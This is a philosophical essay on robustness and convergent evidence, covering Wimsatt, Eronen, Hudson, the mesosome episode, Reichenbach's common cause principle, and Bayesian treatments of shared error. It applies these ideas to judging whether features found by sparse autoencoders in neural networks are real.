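Jaakko Kuorikoski and two colleagues defend a more modest role for Levins's method. They distinguish a model's substantial assumptions, which are about causes, from those that only make the mathematics manageable. If a result still holds when modelers change the mathematical assumptions, it is not an artifact of any one of them. Modelers can then reasonably be more confident in the result, provided they have separate empirical evidence for the substantial assumptions.

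Orzack and Sober's objection mostly does not apply to Wimsatt's kind of robustness, because access to an entity normally involves observing it. Someone who stains a cell, photographs it and records its electrical activity has made three observations. Eronen admits an exception when all the routes are derivations from theory, and says that anyone worried about it can require some observation as well.

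In *The Unity of Robustness*, Dethier says he thinks philosophers have overstated the contrast between agreement among models and agreement among experiments. If a radar gun shows that an object is moving at about 10 metres per second after falling for one second, that is evidence of its speed, and so is the same figure from a good model of free fall. Probability theory has no special rule for evidence from models, so Dethier concludes that agreement among models can confirm a hypothesis on the same terms as agreement among experiments. He seems right, especially since people build models partly from earlier observations. But confirmation also depends on how varied the evidence is, and models with the same core often provide little variety, so the difference between models and instruments is probably one of degree.

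Coko, in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, also distinguishes between results that stay the same when experimenters change the conditions, which he would call "robust", and results on which independent procedures agree, which he would call "multiply determined". Gouy's checks on Brownian movement tested for invariance and helped rule out some causes, but did not show what the cause was. The values of Avogadro's number from resin grains and from radium agreed, and this concordance connected the movement with molecules. Similarly, retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new seed tests for invariance, while comparing one of its latents with a probe's direction tests for concordance. Only the comparison with the probe could reveal a mistake that all sparse autoencoders make.

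### Belief by degrees

Eronen offers a more exact definition than Wimsatt's of 1994, which ends its list of kinds of access with "or the like". Eronen counts X as robust for a scientific community at a given time to the extent that its members can detect, measure, derive or produce X, or use it in explanations, in a variety of independent ways. They don't need to be able to do all of these things. Supernovae are robust although nobody can produce one, and the spectrum of black-body radiation was already robust when nobody before Max Planck could derive it from theory.

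Eronen drops "definable" from Wimsatt's list. Biologists define "gene" in various ways, but the definitions pick out different things, so having many of them is no evidence that genes exist. Eronen adds use in explanations because many philosophers think that a thing's place in explanatory laws is evidence, though fallible, that it is real.

Eronen's main thesis is that robustness justifies the belief that X is real, and that the more robust X is, the stronger the justification. Only the justification comes in degrees. Electrons are no more real than Higgs bosons, but when Eronen was writing, physicists had far more independent ways of studying electrons. He accepts the surprising consequence that we can have better reason to believe in neurons than in some fundamental particles. If he is right, the fact that a network's features are spread over many artificial neurons is no reason to doubt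 that they are real.

Eronen considers robustness sufficient for justification, but not necessary. People have good reason to believe in the felt quality of their own experiences, for example, because they seem to know it directly. A single method might also be reliable enough on its own. So failing the test doesn't show that a thing is unreal, and Deimos would have been just as real if nobody had corrected the program.

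His main example comes from research on vision. In the late 1960s Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded the electrical activity of single ganglion cells in the cat's retina. These cells form the last layer of the retina and send its signals to the brain. A few behaved oddly. They responded slowly, and their response rose steadily as the light got brighter. Barlow and Levick called them luminance units, but had positively identified only three in a sample of hundreds. Nobody had observed such cells with another technique, and no existing theory accounted for them. Barlow and Levick called it "obviously risky" to conclude that these cells were a distinct type.

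Much later, a separate line of research found ganglion cells that contain a light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin. They respond to light even when experimenters block every signal from the rods and cones, the eye's ordinary light receptors. They make up only about 1–3% of ganglion cells, and they respond slowly and more strongly to brighter light. They are very probably Barlow and Levick's luminance units. Biologists can now stain these cells for melanopsin, record from them with several techniques, and study the effects of knocking out the relevant genes. The cells also help explain how the body's internal clock keeps time with day and night.

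The cells were in the retina all along, but the evidence for them grew stronger. A latent that researchers have found with only one SAE is roughly where the luminance units were in 1969. It may well correspond to something real, but there isn't yet much reason to say so. It is less clear what strengthened the evidence for the cells, since staining for melanopsin might have been convincing enough by itself.

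### Twelve models with the same mistakes

Wimsatt uses the term "pseudo-robustness" for agreement that only looks robust. His most detailed example concerns group selection, which is natural selection among groups of organisms instead of among individuals. A trait that is bad for the individuals who have it might still spread if groups with many such individuals do much better than other groups. From the mid-1960s, most leading theorists doubted that group selection happened to any important extent. Mathematical models seemed to support them, since almost all predicted that it would have significant effects only under extreme conditions, which should be rare in nature.

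The biologist Michael Wade then tested group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles. In some populations individual and group selection favoured the same outcome, and in others they favoured opposite ones. Group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing individual selection over a wide range of conditions.

This led Wade to take a closer look at the models, and he published a review of twelve of them in 1978. Most of their simplifying assumptions were different, but five assumptions kept recurring. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. All five were biologically unrealistic, and each one, on its own, made group selection look much weaker. Wimsatt discusses four and leaves the remaining one to Wade:

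- *A single gene controls the trait.* In Wade's beetles, both kinds of selection acted on traits that depended on several genes.
- *Mating is random across the population.* In a model of group selection, this amounts to assuming that new groups are blends of the old ones. The differences between groups then disappear, and selection has nothing to work on.
- *Groups differ in how long they last, but not in how fast they reproduce.* Differences in reproduction have a far greater effect on selection than differences in lifespan, so the models left out the more important factor.
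- *Individual and group selection always oppose each other.* Wimsatt argues that this is untenable once several genes affect the trait.

Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared prejudice against it can't explain the coincidence. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of simplification. The modellers thought of a group as a collection of individuals instead of as something with its own structure and way of reproducing, which made the false assumptions hard to notice. He sees a similar problem with IQ tests. Designers of new tests chose questions partly because the results agreed with those of older tests, so the agreement is weak evidence that either measures intelligence.

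Applying pᵐ to the twelve models would have been badly misleading. Even if each had a 50% chance of being wrong, twelve independent models would all be wrong only about once in 4,000 cases. All twelve models had led to the conclusion that strong group selection requires extreme conditions. Wade's experiments showed that it doesn't, although they don't establish how common it is in nature, since he worked with laboratory beetles. The experiments could reveal the mistake because they didn't depend on the modellers' assumptions. A thirteenth model from someone with the same habits would probably have led to the same conclusion as the other twelve. For the same reason, comparing SAEs of different sizes can't test the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, because they all rely on it.

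### Hudson's case for a single reliable method

Robert Hudson thinks robustness is credited with results that come from other kinds of reasoning. According to a review of his book *Seeing Things* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that scientists should rely on the most reliable method they have, an approach he calls reliable process reasoning. If the evidence leaves several hypotheses open, they can look for independent evidence that shows which method to trust, which he calls targeted testing. Once they have their best method, the other approaches "can be simply and safely ignored". He also complains that nobody has clearly explained what it means for methods to be independent.

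Hudson is right that one good method can be worth more than several poor ones. A positive result from a method that errs 1% of the time is 99 times more probable if the thing exists than if it doesn't. Five positive results from independent methods that each err 40% of the time are only 7.6 times more probable. Ignoring those five results would still be a mistake, because all six together are about 750 times more probable if the thing exists than if it doesn't.

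The reviewer makes a similar point with a medical example. Suppose one small randomized trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, while ten large case-control studies find that it raises the risk by 1%. Many researchers consider randomized trials more reliable, but a doctor who ignored the other ten studies would be making a mistake. The reviewer also thinks Hudson misplaces the benefit of robustness, because he mostly asks whether agreement shows that the methods are reliable, while most people who appeal to robustness want to know whether the phenomenon is real.

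Hudson applies his view to Perrin. Coko reports that Hudson thinks Perrin had one very reliable method, based on how resin grains thin out with height, and used it to calibrate the others. This fits Perrin's first reaction to Henri's films, which was to doubt Einstein's formula. But the height method assumes that a visible grain in water behaves like a very heavy gas molecule, which was the sort of claim that sceptics doubted. Perrin needed some reason to trust the method, and on Coko's account its agreement with the other methods helped to provide one. The height method also had a 13% error, so it was not an ideal standard for calibration. Coko and Hudson partly agree, because Coko counts the quality of some individual measurements among the strengths of Perrin's argument.

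Wimsatt's 1994 account also allows for calibration. Early in an investigation, scientists use agreement between several methods as a reason to posit an object. Once they accept that it exists, they can treat any remaining differences as information about the methods and calibrate each against the others. Hudson's description may therefore be accurate for mature fields, where scientists already know which instruments to trust, but it is less helpful early on, when no method has much of a track record.

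Eronen replies briefly to Hudson, treating the objections as problems for future work on robustness, not as reasons to give it up. Since he doesn't consider robustness necessary, he can also accept that a single excellent method sometimes justifies belief. He concedes that independence has no fully satisfactory definition, but he thinks it clearly can't mean a lack of correlation, because a mercury thermometer and a radiation thermometer will give correlated readings if they both work. At a minimum, he says, independent methods should not share any assumption that is problematic or unconfirmed.

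### The mesosome

The hardest case for Wimsatt's test is the mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane structure that electron microscopists saw in certain bacteria. According to *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson 2003), microbiologists "discovered" it in the 1950s and 1960s and retracted the discovery in the late 1970s and early 1980s. For about fifteen years, microscopists prepared specimens with a variety of techniques and took the resulting pictures as evidence that mesosomes were real. They eventually concluded that the preparation had produced the structures.

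The historian Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome episode to test robustness and concluded that robustness failed. He thought that microscopists did not use it to decide between conflicting observations, and that their reasoning was circular because they judged experiments by their results. Hudson uses mesosomes as one of the four case studies in *Seeing Things* to argue that working scientists put little weight on robustness.

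Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, reads the history differently. As Wimsatt summarises her account, new evidence that mesosomes were natural structures stopped accumulating, while evidence that they were artifacts continued to grow and came from several directions. By the mid-1980s, microbiologists knew fairly well how to make mesosomes appear or prevent them. The cell's DNA-containing body contracted during preparation and drew the surrounding membrane inwards. Damage to the membrane made this more likely, and breaking its connections to the DNA-containing body made it less likely. On Culp's account, the robust finding was that mesosomes were artifacts, and the claim that they were natural structures failed because it lacked robustness.

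Culp's account explains how the error came to light better than it explains why it lasted so long. Someone in the 1960s who only counted the techniques that showed mesosomes would have had good reason to believe in them. Wimsatt's third and fourth procedures would have been more useful than counting, because mesosomes varied in size and number with the preparation in ways that made no sense for a real part of a cell.

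Eronen classes the mesosome as pseudo-robust. He suggests that phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, was never robust either, because the various ways of detecting it shared unsupported assumptions or had other flaws. Even if phlogiston was slightly robust, he adds, chemists replaced it with oxygen, which is far more robust. This protects the connection between robustness and justified belief. However, robustness in Eronen's definition depends on what a scientific community can do at a given time, and a community can easily be wrong about whether its methods are independent. A microscopist in 1965 could have applied his definition carefully and still concluded that mesosomes were robust.

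## Inferring a common cause from agreement

The common cause of the agreement among pictures of mesosomes was the preparation of the bacteria, not the structure in the living cell that microscopists had inferred. Philosophers usually discuss inferences from agreement to a common cause using a principle from Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956).

### Reichenbach's principle

Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent:

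P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

Reichenbach held that such a correlation exists because A causes B, because B causes A, or because some earlier event C causes both. A common cause C has to meet four conditions, in which P(A | C) means the probability of A given C:

- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not-C) = P(A | not-C) × P(B | not-C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not-C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not-C)

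The two equations express *screening off*, which means that if someone already knows whether C happened, learning about A gives them no further information about B. The two inequalities express the idea that C makes each effect more probable.

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants and the food is sometimes bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) supplies probabilities for it:

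| | Bad food | No bad food | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nights | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Leading man ill | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Leading lady ill | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Both ill | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.073 |
| Both ill, if independent | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.0289 |

The last two rows match on nights with bad food and on nights without it, but differ over all nights together. Learning that the leading man is ill raises the probability that the leading lady is ill from 17% to 43%, because his illness is a sign of bad food. If we already know the food was bad, the probability that she is ill is 80% whether or not he is.

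When screening off holds, the size of the excess is

P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not-C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not-C)]

Here that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0441, which is the difference between 0.073 and 0.0289. If C made no difference to one of the actors, the correlation would disappear.

The principle applies to patterns, not single occasions. On a night when both actors are ill, the probability of bad food is 0.064/0.073, or about 88%, so on roughly one such night in eight their shared illness is a coincidence. A correlation can also have several common causes. If the actors catch colds from the same dresser, they will still tend to be ill together on nights when the food was good.

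### Salmon's argument for molecules

Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, used the principle to defend scientific realism. He compared two seemingly unrelated experiments. One scientist observes smoke particles moving in a gas, works out their average kinetic energy, and uses it to calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of the gas. Another, in a different laboratory, passes an electric current through a solution of a silver salt and weighs the silver deposited on an electrode. Depositing one mole of silver takes 96,487 coulombs of charge. If each silver ion needs one electron's worth of charge, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, a mole contains 96,487 / (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹) ions, or about 6.02 × 10²³, which agrees with the first scientist's result.

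Salmon thought that, without atoms, molecules and ions, this agreement between experiments would be as miraculous as California harvesting as many grapes as Brazil harvested coffee beans in the same year. In a 1984 book, quoted by Mayo (1996) in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, he wrote that if there were no such particles, the experiments would be genuinely independent and their agreement "an utterly astonishing coincidence". The agreement is therefore evidence that the experiments are not fully independent. This is consistent with Wimsatt's demand for independent methods, because he wanted methods that fail independently. When the methods work, their results should depend on the same thing.

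Salmon argued, against instrumentalists who treat the match as a brute fact, that a regularity of this kind needs a causal explanation. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides vary with the position and phase of the moon, and they rightly thought that they did not understand why. The example will not persuade someone who doubts that every regularity has an explanation.

Another problem is that Salmon's argument doesn't follow from Reichenbach's principle, though it is similar in spirit. The principle applies to correlations, which need events that sometimes happen and sometimes don't, and Avogadro's number never changes. Salmon conceded that the common cause here is not an event but "a common constant underlying structure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example of the same difficulty. British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both seem to descend from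 a Moorish dish that Sephardic Jews took to Britain and Portuguese traders took to Japan. The dish is a common cause in the ordinary sense, but Reichenbach's conditions don't apply to it because there are no probabilities to put into them.

### Sea levels, bread prices and likelihoods

The principle also has counterexamples. Salmon came to think that some common causes don't screen off their effects. When a high-energy photon hits an electron, the energy divides between them at random, but the two shares have to add up to the original energy. If a particular split has a probability of 0.1, the probability that both particles have the matching energies is also 0.1, not the 0.1 × 0.1 that screening off would require. Quantum mechanics provides more counterexamples of this sort. These cases matter little for neural networks, since nothing forces the random outcomes of one training run to balance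 those of another.

A more relevant objection, from Sober (2001) in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices*, is that two quantities can be correlated without a common cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the centuries, so bread tends to be expensive in years when the water is high. Suppose someone records both at eight evenly spaced dates, and both have risen steadily. The last four readings of each will be above its average, so the two are high together on half of the dates. If they were independent, we would expect a quarter. Yet nobody thinks that the sea raises the price of bread, and Sober wrote that "we do not feel driven to explain this correlation by postulating a common cause" (quoted by San Pedro in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*).

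Defenders of the principle reply that it doesn't cover this kind of correlation. A high year usually follows another high year, so yearly sea levels are not separate draws from a fixed distribution, and one can't estimate probabilities from their frequencies. The reply is fair, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a strict rule against such data would also exclude the theatre company example, because an actor who is ill tonight will probably still be ill tomorrow. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, found problems both with attempts to explain the sea-level example away and with attempts to show that it makes no practical difference.

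When scores from two neural networks both rise during training, a correlation between them is poor evidence that the networks share anything. Almost every measure of competence rises during training, so a score from a network learning chess will correlate with one from a network learning to transcribe speech.

Sober did not conclude that people should stop inferring common causes. Sober (1984), in *Common Cause Explanation*, had already drawn on evolutionary biology to ask when a common cause explains a match better than separate causes do. By 2001 he thought that the kernel of truth in Reichenbach's principle was about evidence, and that the central idea was the *Likelihood Principle*. On this view, evidence E favours a common cause over separate causes if

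P(E | common cause) > P(E | separate causes)

and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. There is no general rule that correlations have common causes. One has to ask, case by case, how surprising the match would be without one. If the sea and the price of bread each tend to rise for reasons of their own, a correlation between them is practically certain, and a common cause could hardly make it more probable.

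Most of Salmon's argument still holds after this change, and it no longer needs a correlation. Suppose that, without molecules, the figure from electrolysis could have fallen anywhere across twenty powers of ten, each as probable as the next. The chance that it would land within 20% of the figure from smoke particles is then just under 1%. If molecules exist and the measurements are careful, a match that close is nearly certain, which makes it more than a hundred times as probable as it would be without them. These numbers are invented, but the comparison has the right form, and it shows that Salmon ruled out *unrelated* causes for the two figures. The match equally supports any other hypothesis that makes it just as probable.

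### Five sources of agreement between networks

Agreement is therefore evidence of some common cause, but it doesn't show which one. Mayo's photographs with the persistent halo are one example, and the history of Brownian movement is another. Mayo notes that some people took estimates of molecular magnitudes from before Perrin's work as evidence that attraction and repulsion between molecules, not random collisions, kept the grains moving.

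The immediate common cause of the match between Bricken and colleagues' two Arabic latents is the text given to both networks. It is harder to explain why both networks developed a latent that responds to Arabic script at all.

One can picture the possible answers as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one item to another means that it directly influences it. Each network has a chain of arrows:

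structure in the world → training data → network → analyst's report

Each of the two chains ends in a report that the feature is present. The reports can agree because the chains share an item or because something else affects both chains. At least five things could explain the agreement.

One possible common cause of agreement between two networks is *structure in the world*. People write a great deal of text in Arabic, and some of it ends up in the training data of both networks. Another possible cause is *the training data*, which may have peculiarities that reflect only how it was collected. If a faulty program left the same stray code in a million documents, two networks trained on those documents might both represent that code.

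The architecture and training procedure directly affect both networks. They include the rules for splitting text into tokens, which could lead both networks to represent the first half of a split Arabic character.

The fourth candidate is *descent*. Developers sometimes train one network on text generated by another, or train two networks on the output of a third. In the graph, an arrow then runs from one network into the training data of another. If that arrow connects the two networks under comparison, one determination is a cause of the other, and Reichenbach's principle gives no reason to look for a common cause as well. Coko calls procedures theoretically independent if they rest on different assumptions, and genetically independent if nobody derived one, or its result, from another. Agreement between two witnesses is weak evidence if one learned the story from the other, even if they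 stood on opposite sides of the street.

Finally, *the analyst's method* can affect both reports directly, not through the networks. A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary of directions whatever the activations are like. Or an analyst might ask one language model to label the latents of both networks. If the model tends to give vague labels such as "foreign text", many labels will match even where the latents don't.

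In standard causal graph theory, the direct causes of an item screen it off from everything except its own effects. In this graph, the world influences a network only through its training data, so once the data are fixed, the world makes no further difference. Two networks with the same training data will therefore agree just as much about a quirk of the data as about a fact of the world. Bricken and colleagues' networks differed only in seed, so their agreement is good evidence that the Arabic latent was not an accident of one random starting point, but it doesn't show whether the source was the world, the data, the training set-up or the SAE.

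### Which source each conclusion needs

Conclusion A, that the feature is a real part of this network's computation, requires the agreement to come from the network and not from the method. How the network acquired the feature does not matter, so a latent for stray code can be as much a part of the computation as a latent for Arabic. The graph is smaller when several methods agree about a single network. The network has an arrow into each method's result, and so does any assumption the methods share. At least one method must also involve an intervention, to show that the network uses the feature.

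Conclusion B, that the feature is of a kind that recurs across networks, needs a source that acts on each network separately. The world, the data and the training set-up all qualify, but each predicts a different range of networks with the feature. If it comes from one faulty data set, only networks trained on that data set should have it. If it comes from the rules for splitting up text, it should occur wherever developers use those rules. If it comes from Arabic writing, it should occur in any sufficiently capable network that has learned from enough Arabic. The feature also recurs when networks inherit it from a common ancestor, but this isn't evidence that networks trained separately would each learn it.

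Conclusion C, that the feature tracks structure in the world, requires the world to be a source of the agreement. If the data's quirks, the training set-up, descent from a common network or the method would have produced the same agreement even if C were false, the agreement is no evidence for C. C could still be true. For example, one network might have learned a feature from the world and passed it on to ten others. The feature would then track the world in all eleven, but the ten copies would add no evidence for C.

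Evolutionary biology has the same two explanations with their roles reversed. Biologists call a similarity between species a *homology* if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and a *homoplasy* if it arose separately. A biologist reconstructing a family tree looks for homologies and has to avoid mistaking homoplasies for them. Sharks and dolphins have similar outlines because both have to move fast through water, not because they inherited the shape from a common ancestor, so their outlines are evidence about water. Someone arguing for conclusion C wants networks to resemble each other as sharks and dolphins do, and common descent could undermine the argument.

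The details of a match can help show whether it comes from a common origin. English words that begin with "f" often have Spanish counterparts that begin with "p", as with "fish" and "pez" or "father" and "padre". The meanings of these words don't favour either sound, so the pattern points to a shared ancestor, Proto-Indo-European. Likewise, if two networks share an arbitrary oddity that doesn't help predict text, descent or a shared quirk of the data becomes more probable. A shared feature that any good predictor of text would need is little evidence for or against descent.

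### Varying one source at a time

To find out which source is responsible, researchers can change one and keep the others as they were:

| Source | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's method | Use a probe or an intervention instead of an SAE | The networks |
| Architecture and training procedure | Train a different kind of network, or cut the text into different tokens | The data and the method |
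| Training data | Collect new texts about the same world in a different way | The training set-up and the method |
| Descent | Leave out all text written by other networks | The training set-up, the method and the rest of the data |
| Structure in the world | Remove the structure, for instance by leaving out all Arabic script | The training set-up, the method and the rest of the data |

If the agreement persists after a change, it did not depend on that source alone. The source was contributing if the agreement disappears. Researchers can't remove Arabic from the world, so they have to make the change in the last row through the data, either by filtering real texts or by writing artificial ones without the structure.

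The last row matters as much as the others for conclusion C. If agreement persists through changes of method, architecture and data, the world is the best remaining candidate, but only if nobody has overlooked a sixth possible cause. If the agreement also disappears when the Arabic is absent, that is direct evidence that Arabic was a cause. Reichenbach's two inequalities require this dependence, since a cause has to make its effects more probable than they would be without it.

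Salmon thought that inferring a common cause requires tracing a causal process from the cause to its effects, in addition to finding a pattern of probabilities. He identified real causal processes by their ability to carry a mark. A car that scrapes a wall keeps the scratch, but its shadow regains its shape as soon as it has passed the wall. Researchers should be able to mark training data in a similar way. They could replace one Arabic letter with an invented symbol in only one network's data, then check whether a latent in that network, and not in the other, responds to the symbol as part of Arabic script.

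Changing one source at a time can also mislead. Suppose a network will develop an Arabic latent if its data contain plenty of Arabic, or if it learns from the outputs of a network that already has one. When both sources are present, removing only one leaves the agreement intact, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The researcher would have to remove both to discover the mistake.

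Comparisons of commercial models usually have the opposite problem, because too many things change at once. Two companies' models may differ in size, architecture, data and tokens. If their features still match, none of those differences was enough to break the agreement, but if they don't match, we can't tell which difference was responsible. The models may also be less independent than they look, since both companies probably collected much of their text from the same websites.

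Screening off provides another check that needs no new training. Suppose two Arabic latents are each active on 80% of Arabic tokens and almost never on anything else. If Arabic script were all that linked them, both would be active on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of Arabic tokens. If the figure is 79%, the latents are inactive on nearly the same Arabic tokens, and "Arabic script" is too coarse a description of what they share. The extra agreement might come from how the text was tokenized, or from a real distinction in Arabic, such as the one between the prefix "al-" and the words it attaches to. A researcher could separate these explanations by tokenizing the same text differently.

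## How much agreement is worth when errors are shared

Eronen's example of two thermometers showed that methods can have correlated readings and still be independent in the sense a convergence argument requires, which is that they don't tend to go wrong together. If the scale on one thermometer has slipped, the other still works, but if someone has left both next to a burner, both will read too high.

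Determinations have *error independence* if, when the hypothesis is false, one determination's wrongly favouring it makes the others no likelier to do so. For two reports in favour of a hypothesis H, called R₁ and R₂, this means

P(R₁ and R₂ | not-H) = P(R₁ | not-H) × P(R₂ | not-H)

The matching condition for the case in which H is true is

P(R₁ and R₂ | H) = P(R₁ | H) × P(R₂ | H)

These are Reichenbach's two screening-off equations, with the hypothesis in place of the bad food. When both hold, the reports are *conditionally independent*. They can still be correlated overall, as the two actors' illnesses were.

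### Ten reports of one feature

The *Bayes factor*, in its usual sense, is Psillos's f turned upside down: how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on H by it gives the new odds. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that the Bayes factors of conditionally independent reports multiply:

BF(R₁ and R₂) = BF(R₁) × BF(R₂)

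Suppose ten tests all detect a feature. Each was certain to detect it if it exists, and had a 0.2 probability of a false positive if it doesn't. The Bayes factor of one positive result is 1/0.2, or 5. If the errors are independent, the Bayes factor of all ten is 5¹⁰, or about 10 million.

If there is also a 5% chance of a shared fault that makes all ten report the feature even when it doesn't exist, the probability of ten wrong reports is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰, which is very slightly more than 0.05. The Bayes factor is therefore just under 1/0.05, or 20, and adding more determinations subject to the same fault cannot raise it above 20.

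| Determinations that report the feature | Bayes factor, independent errors | Bayes factor, 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 125 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 20.0 |

Someone who first gave the feature a 1% chance of existing should now give it 99.999% if the errors are independent, but only 17% if the shared fault is possible. Two determinations with independent errors are stronger evidence than any number of determinations that might share this fault.

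Raising the limit requires making the shared fault less likely or adding a determination that the fault can't affect. An eleventh determination that is immune to the fault but otherwise no better than the rest would raise the Bayes factor from 20 to about 100. Wade's beetle experiments were a determination of this kind.

The calculation also shows why methods can safely share some assumptions. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods rely on completely separate theories. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, for example. If the chance that wave optics is wrong in a relevant way is one in a billion, sharing that assumption still allows a Bayes factor of up to a billion.

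A low limit is not evidence that the hypothesis is false. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty studied a substance that could pass hereditary traits from one type of bacteria to another. They had six kinds of evidence that it was DNA, including its chemical composition, its absorption of ultraviolet light and the effect of an enzyme that breaks down DNA. But all six relied on the same method of purifying the substance. Critics suspected that it still contained too little protein for the tests of the time to detect, and that this protein passed on the traits. They had found a real weakness in the argument, but DNA did carry the traits.

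### Twenty estimates worth fewer than two

When determinations give numbers instead of yes-or-no reports, researchers often average them. Suppose that n estimates have errors with the same variance, σ², and that the correlation between any two of the errors is r. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

An average of m estimates with uncorrelated errors has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of estimates:

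m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty estimates with r = 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9, uncorrelated estimates. Adding more raises the effective number toward 1/r, which is 2, but never past it. With r = 0.1, twenty estimates are worth about 6.9, and the limit is 10.

The r in this formula is the correlation between *errors*. The readings of two good thermometers can have a correlation close to 1 even if their errors are independent.

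The effective number measures how much averaging reduces error, but it can be a poor guide to the strength of yes-or-no evidence. In the example with the shared fault, the correlation between the errors of any two determinations is only about 0.17 when the feature doesn't exist. Many such determinations are worth nearly six independent ones by the formula, but fewer than two by the Bayes factor. A rare fault that affects every determination at once has little effect on the correlation between pairs, but it greatly weakens the evidence from all ten agreeing.

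### Jurors who hear the same evidence

The best-known argument for trusting the agreement of many people is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. It assumes that each juror is more likely than not to vote correctly, and that the votes are independent given the truth. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 jurors and about 98% of the time with 101.

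Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that this would require a new, independent piece of evidence for each new juror. Real jurors all hear the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime, that hair can mislead them all.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. The votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth. For example, if an observer knows the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty", the observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote "not guilty" too.

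Let e be the probability that the evidence points to the truth, and M the probability that a majority interprets the evidence as an ideal observer would. Then

P(majority is right) = e × M + (1 − e) × (1 − M)

The second term covers cases in which the evidence is misleading but the majority also misreads it, so that the two mistakes cancel out. If e is 0.9 and each juror has a 60% chance of reading the evidence correctly, the results are as follows:

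| Jurors | Separate evidence for each juror | The same evidence for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
| Limit for very large juries | 100% | 90% |

Adding jurors makes the verdict more likely to match what the evidence suggests, but it can't correct misleading evidence. Earlier models allowed for other kinds of dependence, such as jurors who follow an opinion leader. According to Dietrich and List, the probability of a correct verdict in these models usually still approached certainty, only more slowly, whereas shared evidence keeps it below certainty. Some standards of proof may therefore be impossible to meet. If guilt and innocence were equally probable before the trial in this example, even a unanimous verdict from an enormous jury would make guilt only 90% probable, so a court that required 95% could never convict.

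Networks trained on the same data set with different seeds resemble these jurors. Suppose nearly all the Arabic text in a data set comes from news sites. The networks might then represent Arabic script and news reporting as a single property. Training a thousand more networks would add evidence that this data set leads to such a feature, but not that Arabic script and news reporting go together in the world. The extra networks would therefore support conclusion B, at least for networks trained on this data set, but not conclusion C.

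A majority of networks may be even less reliable than a majority of jurors. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence correctly, whatever the evidence is. Networks with the same architecture could share a tendency to misinterpret certain data. If each had a 40% chance of reaching the ideal interpretation, a majority of 101 networks would miss it about 98% of the time.

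### Two instruments or the same one twice

Hartmann and Bovens (2001) reported that a hypothesis sometimes gets more support from a single instrument than from several independent ones. This is surprising because, if shared errors are the problem, we would expect two reports from different instruments to be better than two from the same one.

The model in Bovens and Hartmann (2002), *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assumes that an instrument either works perfectly or is a "randomizer", which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. Let r now be the probability that an instrument works. In the simplest case, where the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, two positive reports have these Bayes factors:

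- From the same instrument: [r + a²(1 − r)] / [a²(1 − r)]
- From two independent instruments: {[r + a(1 − r)] / [a(1 − r)]}²

If r and a are both 0.5, the Bayes factor for two positive reports is 5 with one instrument and 9 with two. But if r is 0.2 and a is 0.1, it is 26 with one instrument and about 12 with two. A broken instrument that gives positive reports at random one time in ten will rarely give two in a row, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works. One positive report from each of two instruments leaves more doubt about whether they work. The single instrument is better when (1 − a)(1 − r) is more than ½, which means that instruments are often broken (low r) and broken ones seldom give positive reports (low a).

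This depends on broken instruments giving a new random answer each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assumes instead that unreliable sources are systematically biased, and finds that variety is then better than repetition. Suppose, for example, that one broken instrument in ten always gives a positive report and the other nine never do. With r still at 0.2, the Bayes factor from one instrument stays at 3.5 however often it is used, while two instruments still give about 12.

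Claveau and Grenier explain that in Claveau's model, too, varied evidence can support a hypothesis less than similar evidence does when the sources are very likely to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects to both models because their unreliable instruments provide no relevant information. The objection is fair, since a bad thermometer usually still reads higher in hot water than in cold.

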